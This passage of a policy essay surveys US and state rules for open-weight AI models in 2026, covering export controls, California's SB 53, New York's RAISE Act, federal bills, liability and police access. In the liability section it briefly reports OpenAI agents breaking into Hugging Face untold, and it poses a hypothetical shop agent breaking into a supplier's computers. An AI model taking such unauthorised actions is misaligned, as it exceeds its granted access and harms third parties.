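The American debate in July 2026 was as much about the models being Chinese as about their dangers. Kimi K3 reopened a debate in Washington over whether open-weight models should face limits like those on advanced chips, according to *China* (2026), a note from the risk consultancy AKE. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare reported a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described sanctions as "on the table". The industry letter described earlier was a response to this talk of restrictions.

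By early December, no general ban on private companies using Chinese models appears to have followed. Congress has a narrower bill, the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October. It would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Checking what a supplier built its software on is much harder than deleting an app from an official's laptop, because so many derivatives carry no record of their origin. An agency that bought Cursor's uncredited Kimi feature, for example, might not have known that it ran on a Chinese model.

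Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) considers the trade argument more plausible than other arguments against open weights. Bessent had warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". But a ban designed to punish distillation would be poorly suited to preventing misuse, since a law-abiding bank would lose access to Kimi while a criminal could still use Amazon's Ergo. The Tech Policy Press article opposes bans on open models, foreign or domestic, but argues that their developers should be required to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. That seems a better starting point because it depends on what a model can do, not on where its developer is based.

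### What export controls can reach

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the two models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government had lifted the controls by early July (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

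The order worked because every user depended on Anthropic's service. Export licensing requires an exporter who can refuse to send something. Once a model's weights are published, the developer can't stop someone in Tehran from copying them from a stranger in Toronto. A US rule of January 2025, which the next administration abandoned, controlled the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones.

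Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A government could forbid a company to publish a particular model while the weights are still private. It can also control access to a hosted model, as one did in June, or the supply of chips that a foreign laboratory needs to train its next model. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of Congress were pushing in November for stricter chip controls in the year-end defence bill. Chip controls can slow the training of a future Kimi model but don't affect copies people have already downloaded. American export controls cover what leaves the country, so keeping Chinese weights out would require a different kind of law.

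Blanket export bans, one way to control publication, would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access, according to Just Security. They would also do little about domestic misuse, such as fraud, because they apply only to foreign persons.

### How the states treat published weights

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, all based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It is much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and the California State Assembly's analysis called its approach "very light-touch".

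SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It covers any "frontier model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report, which can be a model card, with the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. A large developer, with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Only large developers can be fined under the law, by up to a million dollars per violation.

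Whether someone counts as a frontier developer depends on how much computing power they have used or intend to use, so a volunteer who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it for a few hours is far below the threshold.

Some parts of the law fit open models badly. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the developer of an open model may never discover one. One kind of incident is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but anybody may have permission to access and modify an open model's weights. The law would still cover a catastrophe that someone caused with an altered copy, if the developer heard about it.

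Another definition in SB 53 addresses a problem in measuring marginal risk. If each model is compared only with earlier ones, a series of small increases could add up. Under SB 53, a danger does not count as catastrophic risk if it comes from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore excuse dangerous advice by showing that a textbook contains it, but not by showing that last month's open model gave the same advice.

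New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. An amendment adopted California's revenue test of 500 million dollars for large developers. It also cut the maximum fine from 10 million dollars to 1 million for a first violation and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedures before it published a model, but they cannot track the weights afterwards.

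A revenue test can miss a rich laboratory that gives its models away. New York lawmakers have proposed a second version of the RAISE Act that would also cover any developer that spent more than a billion dollars on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A spending test would fit open-weight developers better, since many of them spend heavily and charge nothing for the model.

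### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, federal rules remain mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June created a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, MeriTalk reported. This goes further than the monitoring the NTIA recommended in 2024, but developers can still decline.

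Three bills would go much further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In principle, this proposal suits open weights best, because regulators cannot recall an open-weight model after release and so have good reason to examine it first. It would also be the most demanding proposal for open-weight developers, since regulators with only one chance to assess a model would probably want a wider margin of safety. Independent organisations would do the testing, so the quality of the regulator's decision would depend on the quality of their tests.

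If Heron, the imaginary voice project, needed approval, it would have to pay for tests and delay each release, with no income to cover the cost. Its sixty volunteers might well give up. Whether they would have to apply depends on how the final law defines an advanced model. A definition like California's would exclude Heron by a wide margin, but it would also leave the project free to publish the voice-copying part.

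The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. The Commerce Department could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to one sponsor's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), the bill includes civil penalties and emergency powers. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If models keep improving at their 2026 pace, open models could by then be better than any model on sale today.

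The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. No contract between the two companies covered the attack, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in.

Liability is harder to assign once a model is out of its developer's control. Suppose a shop runs an agent built on somebody's published weights, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to check a delivery date. The shop chose the agent and gave it access to the internet. A tinkerer may have fine-tuned it, and the original developer may never have heard of the tinkerer or the shop. If the law held the original developer responsible, the disclaimers in an OpenRAIL licence would give little protection, because they bind people who accept the licence and the supplier never did. A company could insure itself, but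 volunteers with no company behind them might have to pay the damages themselves. A fair rule would therefore have to divide the blame according to who could have prevented the agent's action.

This kind of liability would also fail to cover much of what people fear from open models. When a scammer uses Heron to copy a grandson's voice, the model does what its user intended, so a rule about unintended actions would seem to leave the case to fraud law.

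Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which she has since revised, required a transparency report from every frontier developer and set penalties of up to a million dollars per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). For an open-weight developer above the threshold, the reporting would add little to an ordinary model card.

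The AI Kill Switch Act also shows how easily a rule written for closed services can fail to fit open models. It would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, which no developer can do once it has published the weights. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that took more than 100 million dollars of computing to train and earned an operator at least 500 million dollars in the previous year. A free model that earns its developer very little would not be covered, even though nobody can shut it down. A cloud company that earned enough from renting out the same model might be covered, and it could at least shut down its own service.

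The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model before release, extendable by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects developers from indefinite delays, but it also means that open weights could be released permanently before the agency had finished its review. The bill would also require a new review after a substantial modification, so its effect on fine-tuners would depend on whether it treated them as developers.

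These bills have little time left in the present Congress, and any that do not pass will have to be reintroduced in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### What the police can ask for

If police suspect someone of using ChatGPT for fraud, OpenAI has records they can ask for. If the suspect used an open-weight model instead, police may have to settle for a cloud company's billing records or seize the suspect's computer.

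RUSI wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminal use becomes routine. It also wants guidance, relationships and technical skills in place by then. The rise in attacks since September suggests there is little time. Clear powers would also matter for innocent users, because someone who downloads an abliterated model may be a fraudster, a novelist or a researcher, and the download alone is poor evidence of which.

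Rules for hosts and cloud companies could help the police without giving small developers more work. A host could record who uploaded a model, and a cloud company could check the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run Kimi. Neither measure would do much to prevent misuse of small models that run on a laptop, and checking every customer would take some privacy away from the hospitals and dissidents that open weights are supposed to protect.

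### Small projects, foreign rivals and big companies

The most common objection is that regulation gives small projects more paperwork than they can handle. Large companies have compliance departments, while Heron has a volunteer who knows a bit about copyright. Supporters of regulation usually reply that most rules apply only above a size or income that no volunteer project will reach.

| Rule | What brings a developer under it | A project like Heron |
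|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | More than 10^23 operations, with lighter duties for open source | Almost certainly outside |
| EU duties for systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Outside |
| SB 53, short report | More than 10^26 operations | Outside |
| SB 53, safety framework and fines | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Outside |
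| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | More than $100 million of training and $500 million of revenue from the system | Outside |
| National AI Charter Act (proposed) | Being an "AI company", which the framework does not define | Possibly inside |

The last row comes from a framework by Representative Pramila Jayapal, which is not yet a bill. Companies worth at least a billion dollars would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). If Heron set up a company to accept donations, that company might need a federal charter to exist. The objection about small projects is strong against a proposal like this and fairly weak against California's law.

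Another objection is that strict rules will push the work abroad. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Universities and start-ups that cannot afford to train a model will build on whatever models are available. This is a good argument against a ban, but a requirement to publish a model card is unlikely to drive developers abroad. Europe's Act also applies to foreign companies that supply models to the European market, so moving abroad does not remove a company's duties under the Act. Those duties would be harder to enforce against a Chinese laboratory with no European office or customers.

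Critics also suspect that large companies want rules that hurt their rivals. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but also sees a commercial motive, because cheaper open models now threaten them. Revenue thresholds offer some protection, since they place the heaviest duties on the companies accused of lobbying for the rules. They offer less to a mid-sized developer that earns enough to be covered but not enough to absorb the cost easily. It would also matter who designed the tests, since closed companies would have an interest in writing tests that open-weight models automatically fail, by assuming that every model has a filter and a monitored account.

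Mishcon de Reya recommends that rules focus on a model's capabilities, its risks and the controls that can work, and not on openness alone. But capabilities are harder to measure than revenue or the amount of computing used in training. If an exemption from testing depended on capabilities, a volunteer project would have to test its model to find out whether it qualified. Computing is a convenient first screen because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts.

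The threshold is also becoming less reliable. As small models catch up with large ones, abilities that once took 10^26 operations will keep appearing in models trained with fewer. In SB 53, California's legislature found that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and it told a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. The department can recommend a lower threshold, but each reduction would cover more of the small projects that the threshold was meant to exempt.
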